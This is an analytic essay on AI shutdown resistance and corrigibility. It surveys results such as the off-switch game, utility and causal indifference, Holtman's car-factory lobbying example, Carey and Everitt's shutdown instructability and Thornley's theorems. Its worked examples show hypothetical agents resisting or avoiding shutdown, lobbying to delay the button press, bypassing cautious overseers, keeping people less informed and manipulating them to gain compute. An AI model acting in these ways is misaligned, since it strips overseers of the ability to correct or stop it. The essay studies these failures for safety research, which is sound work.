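Gallow mentions but sets aside the objection that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than something picked at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this objection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by considering only the goals that fit an agent's training.

Krakovna and Kramar give the example of CoinRun, a game in which an agent had to reach a coin at the end of each level. Throughout training, the same moves achieved both "get the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar use the term *training-compatible goal set* for the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and this set includes both goals.

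They then put the agent in a situation it has never met. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to further unfamiliar situations. A *recurrent* state is one the agent can keep returning to, such as a charging dock, whereas it enters the shutdown state only once and never leaves. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5 and the dock 0.3. The agent can reach the dock in one step and return every second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visits count for 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + ... = 5.3, so the dock is worth about 1.6 in total. If the agent has no better option, it shuts down.

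Swapping the two rewards makes the dock worth 5 × 5.3, or about 26, and shutdown only 0.3, so the agent stays on. Neither state appeared in training, so the new goal fits the training rewards as well as the old one. By Turner and Tadepalli's count, if the swap works with *n* different recurrent states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals related by such swaps favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when *n* is 9.

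The swap is certain to work only if the discounted visits add up to more than 1. If the first visit to the dock came at step 20, the sum would be only 0.7 at a discount factor of 0.9, but about 41 at 0.99. A more patient agent can therefore use more recurrent states, and a larger share of its possible goals favour staying on.

The result also depends on how the model treats being off. In the two-room world of Turner and colleagues, the agent receives the off state's reward at every later step, but here it receives that reward only once. If it received the reward at every step, one swap might not be enough to make the agent stay on. For example, if the reward is 5 for shutdown and 4 for a dock that the agent can visit only every second step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would shut down both before and after the two rewards were swapped. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards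 are never negative. If they could be, an agent might choose shutdown to avoid further losses, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter showed.

Krakovna and Kramar's most demanding assumption about the environment is that the agent can't reach any situation from its training once it is in the new one. An assistant that gets a shutdown warning halfway through a list of maths problems doesn't meet this assumption, because the next problem looks much like the last. They list it among the simplifications they would like others to relax, along with the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks one at random from the compatible set.

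### The albino snake

Thorstad disputes the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake, the first they have seen, and could steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away. They have learned not to steal, so they will probably walk away, however many bad options we list. If all compatible goals were equally likely, experience with goats and garden snakes would give no guidance about albino snakes.

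He says that modern systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases, though not perfectly. A system that has learned to follow people's requests may therefore follow an unfamiliar shutdown request, especially an urgent and well-justified one.

This is a strong objection to using *n*/(*n* + 1) as a forecast. If we think there is an 80% chance that training has taught a system to honour shutdown requests in general, the count applies only to the remaining 20%. With nine recurrent states, the probability that the system avoids shutdown then falls from 90% to 18%.

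However, CoinRun shows that generalising isn't enough to make a system safe. That agent also applied what it had learned to new levels, but it had learned to run to the end. The rules "finish the task" and "finish the task unless someone tells you to stop" lead to the same behaviour in any training where nobody says stop. Which of them a system learns depends on what else its training contained and on which rule is easier to learn, and we can't learn either from the swap of rewards. Thorstad accepts a related worry, that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and welcomes proposals to add more.

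### Valuing the means for their own sake

In the argument so far, the agent wants to stay on as a means to another goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe how training could turn a means into an end.

The model has three states. A common state has a reward of 0, an instrumental state has −1, and the goal has a large positive reward, say 20. Each attempt to move from the common state to the instrumental state succeeds one time in fifteen. From the instrumental state, the agent can go straight to the goal or stay where it is. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state. The agent averages about 1.1 per step if it always moves on, but −1, the worst possible average, if it stays in the instrumental state forever.

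The designers mean to give the agent these rewards but accidentally mix in some of each state's *value*, the rewards an agent can expect from that state onwards. Relative to the common state, the goal has a value of 18.9, and the instrumental state has a value of 16.8 because it is one step from the goal. If the faulty reward is 80% true reward and 20% value, the agent gets about 2.6 in the instrumental state and 19.8 at the goal. An agent that keeps moving between states gets an average of only about 1.3 per step, because it spends so long in the common state. It does better by staying in the instrumental state, where it gets about 2.6 at every step.

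With these numbers, about 13% value in the mixture is enough to trap the agent. According to the paper's first theorem, any fixed share of value, however small, has the same effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

Designers can make this error without meaning to reward intermediate steps. In a common training method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program works out a reward function from their choices. The program treats each choice as a judgement of only what happens in the clip. But people may prefer a clip because it leaves the agent in a good position, and the program then treats being in that position as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant, if each clip shows a single step, the comparisons connect all the states, and people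 choose according to reward plus future value.

A similar failure occurred in an earlier experiment with Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to traverse a ladder to get a key and finish the level, and finishing the level would end the game. Its learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Their example of an AI therapist shows how this could matter outside games. The AI learns from transcripts of professionals treating obsessive-compulsive disorder, who begin by asking patients to resist an urge for perhaps a minute and then gradually lengthen the time. If the learned reward is high for each short success, the AI may keep asking for short abstentions and never cure the patient, since a cured patient no longer needs treatment.

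Shutdown could go wrong in the same way. People usually prefer an assistant that keeps working, because it has to be running to help them. If a program learned from such preferences that running is good in itself, the resulting system would have reason to stay on even after finishing its work. Offering it a successor with the same task wouldn't remove that reason, though it would for a robot whose only goal was to get coffee delivered. An operator can't tell from resistance to shutdown alone whether a system values running in itself or only as a means to finish its task, but could find out by finishing the task another way and seeing whether the resistance stops.

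This extension is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The proof of severe misalignment applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues illustrate the shutdown case only informally, with an agent that earns reward for steps towards its off-switch. They also say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Researchers have known since 1999 how to reward progress without changing which policies are best. Designers can use this method for rewards they add deliberately, but it is harder to correct for foresight that people have unknowingly included in their choices.

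### Many goals, or no maximiser

A real system may have several goals, whether learned or random. Thorstad adds that to predict resistance, we would then also need to know how the system balances its goals when they conflict.

Having many goals doesn't in itself make an agent more willing to stop. If an assistant wants to finish a report, please its user and learn about the subject, shutdown sets back all three. The prediction changes if one of its goals counts against resisting shutdown, such as a wish to obey stop requests. An assistant that weighs this wish against its other goals will resist if doing so advances them enough, whereas one that puts stop requests before everything else will not. The two could behave identically for years, until resisting offered a large enough gain.

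Thorstad compares such a goal to his dog's attitude to disgusting things it finds on walks. The dog prefers eating them to leaving them alone, but drops them when asked. Someone who had only watched the dog eat would be bad at predicting its response to the request. Similarly, a system that usually prefers to keep working may prefer to stop when asked.

The most basic doubt is whether AI systems maximise anything. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who has challenged the description of artificial agents as goal-maximisers. Tarsney assumes maximisation in his proofs, but he doubts the usual reason for expecting it, which is that training or competition will eliminate agents that others can exploit. He cites recent criticism of that reason by Bales and Elliott Thornley.

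The argument's prediction depends on how a system departs from maximising. A system that only makes mistakes may still roughly follow its incentives. But Clark also assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes and put them all on one scale. If a system has no preference between a short run and a long one, and isn't exactly indifferent between them either, no number represents what it would lose by stopping early, so we can't calculate how strong its instrumental reason to keep running is.

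A system that doesn't maximise anything may still not stop when asked. Turner and Tadepalli's random player in Pac-Man survived two times in three without maximising anything. A system might also pursue a goal steadily within one task but show no consistent preferences across tasks. It could then resist one shutdown and accept the next, even with just as much to lose, and its operators would learn more by testing it in both situations than by calculating what it stood to lose.

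## Would an agent unsure of its goal let itself be switched off?

Clark's argument about overseers applied only to settled agents, not to those that are unsure of their goal and can learn about it from people's decisions to stop them. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, analyses a robot that tries to maximise whatever its owner values but doesn't know exactly what that is. The paper shows that this uncertainty can remove the robot's incentive to disable its off switch, if the robot is unsure enough and its owner seldom makes mistakes.

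### Act, stop or ask

Suppose a robot gardener is considering whether to cut down an old tree. If its owner wants the tree gone, felling it is worth 10 to her. If she loves the tree, felling it is worth −10. The robot cares only about her utility, and thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants the tree gone. It has three choices:

- *Act.* It fells the tree without giving her a chance to stop it. This has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
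- *Switch itself off.* The tree stays, which is worth 0.
- *Defer.* It tells her the plan and waits while she decides whether to let it continue or switch it off. If she always chooses what is better for her, this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot's best option is to defer to the human. Disabling the off-switch counts as acting, because it takes the decision away from her, so the robot would give up as much as 4 to keep the switch working.

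The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Call the action's utility to the owner U. Acting gives U, switching off gives 0, and deferring to a faultless owner gives whichever is higher. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the example, deferring gives 4 more than acting, which is the expected harm the owner would prevent, and 6 more than switching off, which is the expected benefit she would allow.

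This works only if the owner's choice depends on what she wants. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to fell the tree at once. So it has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from her. The robot must also be able to learn more about its owner's wishes. If it were unsure of them but could never learn more, it should behave exactly as if felling the tree were certain to be worth 2.

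### How much doubt is enough?

Now suppose that the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever she wants. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting if *e* is below 0.4. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will put up with:

| Robot's confidence that felling is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins if *e* is below |
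|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |

When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot defers only if it thinks its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. Sometimes we want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off-switch.

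The danger comes from misplaced confidence. Suppose the robot gardener is 99% sure it is right but is right only 60% of the time, and its owner errs 5% of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring to her 9.4. It again has an incentive, worth 0.4, to bypass her, even though it still wants only what is best for her. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't tell which plans to propose. In the paper's simulations, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Making it more willing to defer makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

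The paper's own model of human error is kinder to people than a fixed error rate, because it assumes they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of the model, the owner allows an action worth 10 to her 88% of the time but an action worth 1 only 55% of the time. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, its incentive to defer is

(variance of U) × (average responsiveness of her choices to U) − (size of the mean of U) × (probability that she overrules the robot)

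The first product is what the robot gains because her choices depend on what she wants. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. With everything else held fixed, the robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain, and less reason when it expects more utility from acting.

### Which mistakes matter?

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have. They find that the robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. Their calculation implies that deferring is better than acting when the harm the human would prevent is greater than the benefit she would block.

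Some mistakes therefore discourage deference much more than others. If the robot gardener is 99% sure that felling is good, a cautious owner who stops every bad felling but also 2% of good ones prevents an expected 0.1 of harm and blocks about 0.2 of benefit. A lenient owner who never stops a good felling but misses 30% of bad ones prevents 0.07 of harm and blocks no benefit. The robot therefore defers to the lenient owner and bypasses the cautious one. People who supervise dangerous machines are usually told to be cautious, but that caution gives a confident machine a reason to bypass them.

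Higher stakes can reverse this, provided the robot recognises how large the loss would be. If the tree might fall on the house and a bad felling would mean a loss of 1,000, the cautious owner prevents an expected loss of 10, so the robot defers to her even though it is still 99% sure.

### A plus sign in place of a minus

These calculations assume that the robot's doubts are about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they aren't. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a robot learns a person's goal while trying to serve it. The off-switch game is based on this framework.

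In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes what a person wants and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. She recommends a plan, and the robot decides whether to follow her advice. However, one robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus, so it thinks the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54.

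The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be, and knows that the person is almost always right. But it thinks the risky plan is better whatever θ is, so it can only interpret her advice to choose the safe plan as a mistake. The robot's error does harm when θ is 1, which happens in 5% of cases. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can make up.

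Adding an off-switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores the order to shut down for the same reason. Carey then supposes that programmers hard-code the robot to obey that order. The person can now recommend the safe plan and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one. This earns 1 from the nine sound robots in ten and 0 from the faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a way to carry out the risky plan without passing through the situation where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it, and the loss of 50 returns. (Paying the robot for what it loses by shutting down, an approach called utility indifference, also fails here if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny gain.)

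Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had proposed a test for such faults. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the model predicts them badly, the robot defers from then on. Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still be dangerous. It can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it chooses between them itself. Because the two actions look identical to the robot, it sees the person choose "the same" one every time and concludes that it predicts her perfectly. It then starts doing harm as soon as the trial ends, and if the good action is shutting down, it will never shut down.

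None of this contradicts the original theorem, which assumes that the robot draws the right conclusions from what people do. But people need an off-switch most when something else has gone wrong, and the fault may be in the part of the robot's program that gives it a reason to keep the switch. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The robot must also have no reason to remove the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within CIRL but doesn't provide one.

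### When the robot has nothing left to ask

A robot that defers because it is unsure has a reason to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the robot gardener starts out 60% confident that felling the tree is good, and its owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. On Monday she approves the plan, which raises the robot's confidence to 93%, but rain delays the work. On Tuesday she tells it to stop. If the robot treats the two answers as equally reliable, they cancel out and it is 60% confident again. Felling the tree still has an expected value of 2, so the robot fells it. After Monday's approval, it already knew that one refusal wouldn't change its decision, so it had no reason to keep the switch working.

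A better-designed robot would allow for the possibility that she had noticed something new or changed her mind, and would give Tuesday's answer more weight. But it might still find other ways to learn what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has no other source of information, and that a robot with one might disable its switch, learn what it could, and then decide. For example, if the gardener could learn what its owner wants with 95% accuracy by reading her letters, disabling the switch and reading them would be worth 5.5, while deferring to her would be worth 5. Whenever she disagreed with the letters, it would follow the letters. Clark therefore lists the absence of a better source as a condition for deference, along with well-judged doubt and a human whose decisions are informative.

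If the robot has learned correctly what its owner wants, it will stop whenever stopping is better for her, so she loses little when she can no longer make it stop. Losing that control is a problem when the robot has learned the wrong thing, and Carey's faulty robot could study people for years without discovering the misplaced sign. This objection is therefore largely the problem of a faulty starting point again, except that people now have a limited time to find the fault before the robot stops deferring to them.

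According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot that infers a person's goal from her actions can remain unsure of it even if she almost never makes a mistake, because one action can be best for several goals. For example, someone who specifically wants coffee always picks it, while someone who would be equally happy with tea picks coffee half the time. If the robot initially thinks these two preferences are equally likely and sees her pick coffee, it can be only two-thirds sure that she specifically wants coffee, so it can still learn something by asking.

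*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown order as a part of the human's message separate from her preferences about everything else. It requires that her preferences about shutdown and her other preferences not depend on each other. A robot could then know exactly what she wants done in the garden and still need her to tell it whether to stay on.

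### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption, which is least plausible for the powerful systems that cause most concern. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is for the old system or the new one, but she doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

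| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on the old system and 2 on the new one, so she refuses if she has the old system and agrees if she has the new one, for an average result of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst that old code can do is fail harmlessly. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass her sometimes, even though they want the same thing and she never makes a mistake.

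The assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, it asks about only one of the two types of code, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send her more information can also make it defer less. In some games, adding one possible message changes an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does.

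Garber and colleagues also consider a person who draws no conclusions from the assistant's decision to ask her. Giving her more information can make the joint result worse, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

The assistant in the file example bypasses the person because doing so raises her payoff in the model. Garber and colleagues say this can still be a problem, because the payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case a higher payoff could be worse for her. They don't know how often such cases arise outside their examples, and their game has only one round.

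They also assume that the act of asking loses the agent nothing, and credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the original result needs this assumption too. When the gardener is 99% sure, asking even a faultless owner gains it only 0.1, so it won't ask if interrupting her loses it 0.2.

### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the original result depends on assumptions that real systems are unlikely to meet. He adapts Russell's example of an AI assistant, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees nine times in ten, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

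The advantage of asking is so small that Rob should just book if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will be misleading. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Designers could make Rob assume that people never mislead, but Rob would then be bad at any task that requires understanding people, such as playing the board game Diplomacy.

Neth uses this example to distinguish deferring from learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their result with a theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, the theorem still holds for Rob. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob will book regardless of her answer. Doing what she says is worth slightly less, so Rob is willing to hear her answer but not to defer to it.

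Some agents might not want information even when it is free. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will revise their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that sees any chance of revising its beliefs wrongly should sometimes refuse free information. Real systems should allow for that chance, because their hardware can fail and exact revision is often too hard to compute.

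This second argument shows only that such situations exist. Neth replies that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the agent can do something irreversible, such as stopping climate change in a way that permanently turns the sky orange. His case is stronger for misleading answers, which are common in ordinary life.

The off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write down everything people want, and designers wouldn't have to if the robot always deferred. His best point is that once the robot allows for misleading answers, whether it defers depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. These are presumably as hard to specify as the objective was.

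Neth concludes that a proof of deference must rest either on strong assumptions, which may not fit real systems, or on weak ones, which don't prove much. That is a good argument against a guarantee, but designers may be able to use something weaker. The gardener that was 60% sure deferred to an owner who was wrong up to 40% of the time, so an agent with a lot of well-founded doubt can still defer when many of the answers it gets are misleading.

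### A request to stop as a warning

Thorstad thinks arguments for shutdown resistance often miss a lesson of the off-switch game: when people ask an agent to stop, it learns that they think something is wrong, and it should take more seriously the possibility that carrying on will be disastrous. Thornley's theorem, for example, describes an agent that compares running with being off before anyone has asked it to stop.

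Suppose a system expects to gain 10 by its own objective if it carries on, but estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would lose it 5,000. Stopping is worth 0 and would prevent the disaster. Carrying on is worth about 5, so the system prefers to keep running. Then its operators tell it to stop. It estimates that they would do this in 90% of cases where disaster was coming and in 1% of other cases. Its estimate of the probability of disaster therefore rises to about 8%, and carrying on is now worth about −400. The system now prefers to stop, even if it places no value on obedience.

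The possible loss is so large that even weak evidence will make the system stop. It will stop when asked if it estimates that such a request is just over twice as likely when disaster is coming as when it isn't.

Whether the system accepts a request to stop depends on what it believes about the people asking. If it thinks they stop systems mainly to save money or install updates, it learns little from the request. Thorstad suggests that people could say how serious their concern is, which would help unless they called every update an emergency. The system must also not start out too confident that all is well. If it initially put the chance of disaster at one in a million, the request would have to be about 2,000 times as likely when disaster was coming as when it wasn't to persuade it to stop. And it must believe that stopping will help, since a system that thinks its own work is preventing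 the disaster could take the same request as a reason to carry on.

Its objective must also count the disaster as bad. If it scored the same disaster as a loss of 5 instead of 5,000, the request would again have to be about 2,000 times as likely when disaster was coming as when it wasn't. If the objective left the disaster out, no request could persuade the system. The pump controller that ignored the river could learn from an order to stop that the river was running dry, but this would give it no reason to obey.

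Thorstad adds that Thornley's theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that respects people's requests for their own sake, since such an agent would object to tampering with its shutdown button after being asked to stop. It could stop when asked without believing there was any danger.

Thorstad argues that anyone who expects catastrophic resistance has to show that systems will be badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it, even after an emphatic warning. Showing that they will sometimes fail to do what we want isn't enough. He is right about catastrophes, because a system can misjudge many things and still weigh the end of humanity heavily enough to stop when people warn it. His argument is less reassuring when the harm is moderate and the system is sure of itself. A gardener that is 99% sure about the tree will still bypass an owner who wrongly stops one good plan in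 fifty.

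## Can the incentive be designed out, and at what cost?

The robot gardener left its off-switch working only while it had something to learn from its owner. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had set a higher standard in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted a system that accepts correction even when it is certain of a wrong goal. Researchers have since found several ways to remove an agent's reason to interfere with a shutdown button, but most either leave the agent another way to evade human control or make it less useful.

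### What a corrigible agent has to do

In the definition that Carey and Everitt (2023) quote in *Human Control*, a corrigible system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair a safety measure that breaks, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

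For an agent with a utility function and a shutdown button, Soares and colleagues turned this into five requirements, which Holtman (2020) restates in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. The utility function should:

1. make the agent shut down if someone presses the button;
2. give it no reason to prevent the press;
3. give it no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to;
4. give it reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown orders too;
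5. otherwise make it pursue its normal task.

A machine that never did anything would meet every requirement except the last. The second and third requirements are hard to meet together, because a reward large enough to stop an agent from avoiding the button can easily give it an incentive to get the button pressed.

### Why a fixed bonus fails

Holtman demonstrates this with a simulated car factory. An agent runs the factory for 25 time steps and can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each step. A petrol car earns it a reward of 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. People press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the agent influences them. It can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

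The agent obeys the button by building only electric cars after the press, but beforehand it lobbies to delay the press. A step of petrol production is worth 20 and a step of electric production is worth 10, so delaying the press by one step gains 10, while lobbying loses one petrol car, worth 2. In the simulations, the agent lobbies even when one act of lobbying delays the press by only a tenth of a step. When each act delays it by a step and a half or more, people never press the button in the factory's lifetime.

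An obvious remedy is to pay the agent more for electric cars after the press. Holtman tried several rates, with each act of lobbying moving the press by 0.6 of a step:

| Reward per electric car after the press | Earnings per step after the press | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Lobbies for a later press |
| 1.5 | 15 | Lobbies for a later press, but less |
| 2 | 20 | Does not lobby |
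| 2.5 | 25 | Lobbies for an earlier press |
| 3 | 30 | Lobbies for an earlier press from the first step |

Only a reward of exactly 2 works, because the agent then earns 20 per step both before and after the press. The designers have to know that figure before they start the factory. If people choose it only when they press the button, the agent has a reason to lobby them about the figure instead.

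### Paying the agent exactly what it loses

Stuart Armstrong's solution, *utility indifference*, was to have the agent itself calculate the reward that would make being shut down worth as much to it as staying on. For example, a warehouse robot that expects a day of sorting parcels to be worth 40 would add whatever reward makes shutdown worth 40 too. This method failed in Carey's example of the misplaced sign.

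1. The designers give it a normal utility function, which counts sorted parcels and applies as long as nobody presses the button.
2. They give it a second utility function that takes over after a press. This one gives 1 for shutting down and 0 for anything else.
3. They add a compensating term after a press, equal to what the robot would have expected without the press minus what it expects under the second function. Here the term is 40 − 1 = 39.

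A press followed by shutdown is now worth 1 + 39 = 40, the same as a full day of sorting. The robot has already fixed the 39 by its earlier choices, so after a press it can gain only by shutting down. More generally, let *p* be the probability of a press, N what the robot expects if nobody presses the button, and S what it expects from the second function if someone does. Its expected utility is

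(1 − *p*) × N + *p* × (S + N − S) = N

The robot's expected utility no longer depends on the probability of a press, so the robot gains nothing by changing that probability. If the probability were 25% and the robot had no compensating term, its expected utility would be 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 1 = 30.25, and it would give up as much as 9.75 to make sure that nobody pressed the button.

The argument's second premise is that a restriction lowers what the agent can expect to achieve. This design makes that false for shutdown by the button, but not for other restrictions. The robot still maximises expected utility, and its objective may still be wrong.

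The same equation also causes problems. Only N matters to the robot, so it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It would dismantle the radio that receives the stop signal if using the parts let it sort even slightly more parcels. It would also bet at any odds that nobody will press the button, because the compensation would make up for its loss. And if an inspector presses the button whenever she finds a crack in the shelves, the robot loads them as if they were sound, because N covers only the days when she finds no crack.

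Carey and Everitt note that such an agent also has no reason to make sure people give it the right instruction, or to avoid building helpers that ignore shutdown orders. Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered failed the requirement about other agents, and concluded that the problem remained unsolved.

A later version, *causal indifference*, fixes some of these faults. The agent imagines one world in which the stop order comes and another in which it doesn't, assumes it can't change the weight of either, and looks for a plan that does well in both. If the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough, the warehouse robot keeps its radio, because it would need the radio in the world where the order comes. The design changes the argument's first premise, since the agent no longer maximises expected utility using its real beliefs about what its actions will do. But the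 agent still has no reason to keep people properly informed.

Holtman's own solution is a safety layer that transforms the utility function of any utility-maximising agent. It builds on Armstrong's balancing calculation, and Holtman claims that it meets all five requirements, including the one about other agents. Like utility indifference, the layer works on the second premise. Unlike the robot with the dismantled radio, the agent has an incentive to protect the main parts of the layer.

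Holtman's proof covers a large class of what he calls "non-hostile universes". In a hostile one, some outside force may be strong enough to break the layer, and he leaves open how to limit the damage when that happens. He also says he later found a case in which an agent provably meets all five requirements but is still less corrigible than we would like. So the 2015 requirements may be incomplete, and an agent that provably meets them may still be unsafe.

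### When obeying is not enough

Carey and Everitt imagine a very capable chatbot that maximises the time people spend talking to it. If a user tells it to stop, it might open a new window and carry on. It might also steer the conversation so that she never tells it to stop, in which case it hasn't disobeyed anyone. They therefore call a system *shutdown instructable* only if it meets three conditions:

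- *Obedience.* It shuts down, together with any agents it has set up, whenever the person asks.
- *Vigilance.* It behaves so that she does ask whenever, given what she knows, carrying on would be worse for her than stopping.
- *Caution.* She can expect to shut it down without harm.

Without the last condition, a system that would obey any shutdown request could still avoid ever getting one by making itself indispensable, for example by taking over a city's electricity supply.

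Carey and Everitt prove that people can expect to be no worse off with a shutdown instructable system than at a neutral level of welfare. This guarantee still permits some manipulation. In one of their examples, a system cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. It can count as shutdown instructable because people are still better off leaving it on. An agent can therefore meet this standard while increasing its capacity in ways nobody would have agreed to.

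They distinguish this from *shutdown alignment*, which requires only that a system stop whenever stopping is better for the person. If the chatbot manipulates a user, works out what she really wants, and does the opposite of what she tells it, it is still shutdown aligned as long as it stops at the right times. But if she changes her mind and now cares most about being obeyed, this chatbot is worse for her than one that is switched off. An obedient system that keeps her vigilant would still be at least as good for her as having no system, provided the change in her wishes didn't make her less vigilant.

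Utility indifference and causal indifference meet Carey and Everitt's standard only under strong assumptions, chiefly that an agent indifferent to whether it is told to stop will still keep people well enough informed to give the order. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises an objective but considers only policies that satisfy all three conditions. This changes the first premise, because the agent no longer chooses from everything it could do. However, checking whether a policy meets the vigilance and caution conditions requires knowing what is good for the person, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could write that down would need a shutdown button much less. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or penalising effects that are large or hard to reverse.

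### Why a useful agent usually cares about the button

The theorem about shutdown buttons that Thorstad restates comes from Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*. It covers more agents than the earlier results, because it doesn't assume that an agent has a utility function. Thornley considers a *shutdown-influencing state*, in which an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose the chance of a press is 50%, 10% or 90% respectively, and the agent's choice affects nothing else. He makes six assumptions:

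- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It predicts what it will do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind swapping some chance of one for the same chance of the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
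- It prefers one thing to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Such an agent doesn't mind tampering with the button, so it chooses the option most likely to bring about the outcome it prefers. If it prefers carrying on to shutting down, it always tries to prevent the press, because that gives it a 90% chance of carrying on, compared with 50% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it tries to cause a press. If it prefers shutting down, it always tries to cause a press. Under these assumptions, we can rely on an agent to leave the button alone only if it has no preference between carrying on and shutting down.

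Thornley's second theorem shows why a useful agent will seldom be in that position. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 to that short run, because it prefers a long run with 3 to a long run with 2. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. There are 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, so the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them and must have a preference in the other 30 or more.

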